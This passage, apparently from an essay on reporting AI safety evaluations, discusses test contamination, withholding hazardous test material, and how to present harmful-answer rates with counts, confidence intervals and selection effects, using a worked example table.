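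One objection is contamination. If a developer trains a model on published questions, the model's score no longer shows how well it would do on new ones. ISED Canada recommends keeping some questions private, but notes that developers can also use public ones to generate similar training data. Withholding only a few questions therefore offers little protection. If the evaluator withholds many and reports public and private scores separately, every category splits in two, which leaves fewer questions behind each subscore.

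The other objection is that some test material is dangerous in itself. A biological weapons test may contain correct answers to questions about making a weapon, and a collection of successful attacks on a model's safeguards shows readers how to repeat them. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, sorts information into three levels. Under this scheme, developers can publish results on public benchmarks and share detailed methods within trusted networks, but should withhold private datasets and specific model vulnerabilities or disclose them only privately.

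Both objections apply mainly to the questions and answers, not to a list of scores. An evaluator could publish a file in which each line covers one run and gives the item number, the category, a label shared by items from the same source, and whether the model succeeded. A developer can't train a model on the fact that it got item 17 wrong. The file shouldn't include the model's answers, because an answer marked as correct reveals part of the answer key. Category labels may need to be vague if success in a narrow category would tell an attacker what the model can help with.

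When even the scores are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that party in the public report. This allows some outside checking, though readers have to trust the reviewer.

Withholding can also bias what the public sees. Under the Frontier Model Forum's proposal, the level of disclosure for some information, including key findings, may depend on the results. If developers publish reassuring subscores and restrict alarming ones, the published subscores will make the model look safer than the full set would. A report can reduce this problem by stating how many categories the evaluator tested and how many results it withheld.

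### A safety table before and after

Suppose a developer sends a model harmful requests in 12 categories and publishes this table:

| Category | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 0% |
| Fraud | 8% |
| Privacy | 30% |

The developer concludes that the model is safe on chemical weapons and weakest on privacy. A better version of the same table would look like this:

| Category | Distinct requests | Runs per request | Harmful answers in all runs | Requests with at least one harmful answer | 95% interval for similar requests | Chosen before the test? |
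|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 12 | 5 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 0% to 24% | Yes |
| Fraud | 25 | 5 | 10 of 125 | 4 of 25 (16%) | 6% to 35% | Yes |
| Privacy | 10 | 5 | 15 of 50 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 11% to 60% | No |

It would also need a note:

> These are Wilson intervals, calculated from the number of distinct requests. They estimate the share of similar requests that would produce a harmful answer at least once in five attempts. We tested 12 categories and chose two of them in advance. We included privacy because it had the highest rate among the other ten, which had ten requests each. Results for all 12 are in the appendix. We can conclude that the model sometimes gives harmful answers to requests about fraud and privacy. The test doesn't show which category is worse, or rule out harmful answers to as many as a quarter of similar requests about chemical weapons.

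**Counts and denominators** let readers recalculate the results or combine them with other tests. They also show that the reassuring 0% comes from only 12 requests. An exact test comparing 3 of 10 with 4 of 25 gives a p-value of 0.38, so the data don't support the claim that privacy is the weakest category.

A report should state **the numbers of requests and runs** separately so that readers can check whether the developer has treated repeated runs as new evidence. All 15 harmful answers in the 50 privacy runs came from three requests, which the model answered harmfully every time. The runs were not independent, so the interval of 19% to 44% calculated by assuming independence is not valid. The ten harmful answers about fraud came from four requests that the model sometimes handled safely, and these inconsistent failures may need a different remedy from the consistent privacy failures.

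The developer also has to say how it combined the runs. The fraud rate is 8% per attempt but 16% if one harmful answer in five attempts counts as a failure. The higher figure is more relevant to the risk from a malicious user who can keep trying. The International Network warns that the method of combining runs affects what a test measures, and wants evaluators to document it.

**The interval and its method** let readers reproduce the calculation and spot a formula that fails on small counts. For chemical weapons, the usual formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%. The Clopper-Pearson interval would extend to 26% and the Wilson interval to 24%, so the choice between those two makes little difference here.

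A report should state **the target**, which is the set of requests the interval covers. For these 12 chemical weapons requests alone, 60 clean runs give a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 5% on the average failure rate per attempt. The upper bound is much higher for similar requests that the developer didn't test. Someone who deploys the model will usually care about those requests too.

**The number of categories and how they were chosen** let readers allow for selection. If all ten of the categories not chosen in advance had a true rate of 16%, the same as the observed rate for fraud, at least one would have three or more failing requests about 90% of the time. Privacy's 30% is therefore unremarkable as the highest of ten, though it would be more informative if the developer had singled out privacy before the test. The developer can make such an advance choice checkable by registering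 the list of categories with an outside party beforehand.

**The permitted interpretation** lets readers compare the developer's other statements with the evidence. If a press release calls the model "safe on chemical weapons", readers can see that the claim goes beyond what a clean result on 12 requests supports. It also gives journalists and policymakers something accurate to quote. The developer should write a version for each plausible result before the test, when it doesn't yet know which one it will publish.
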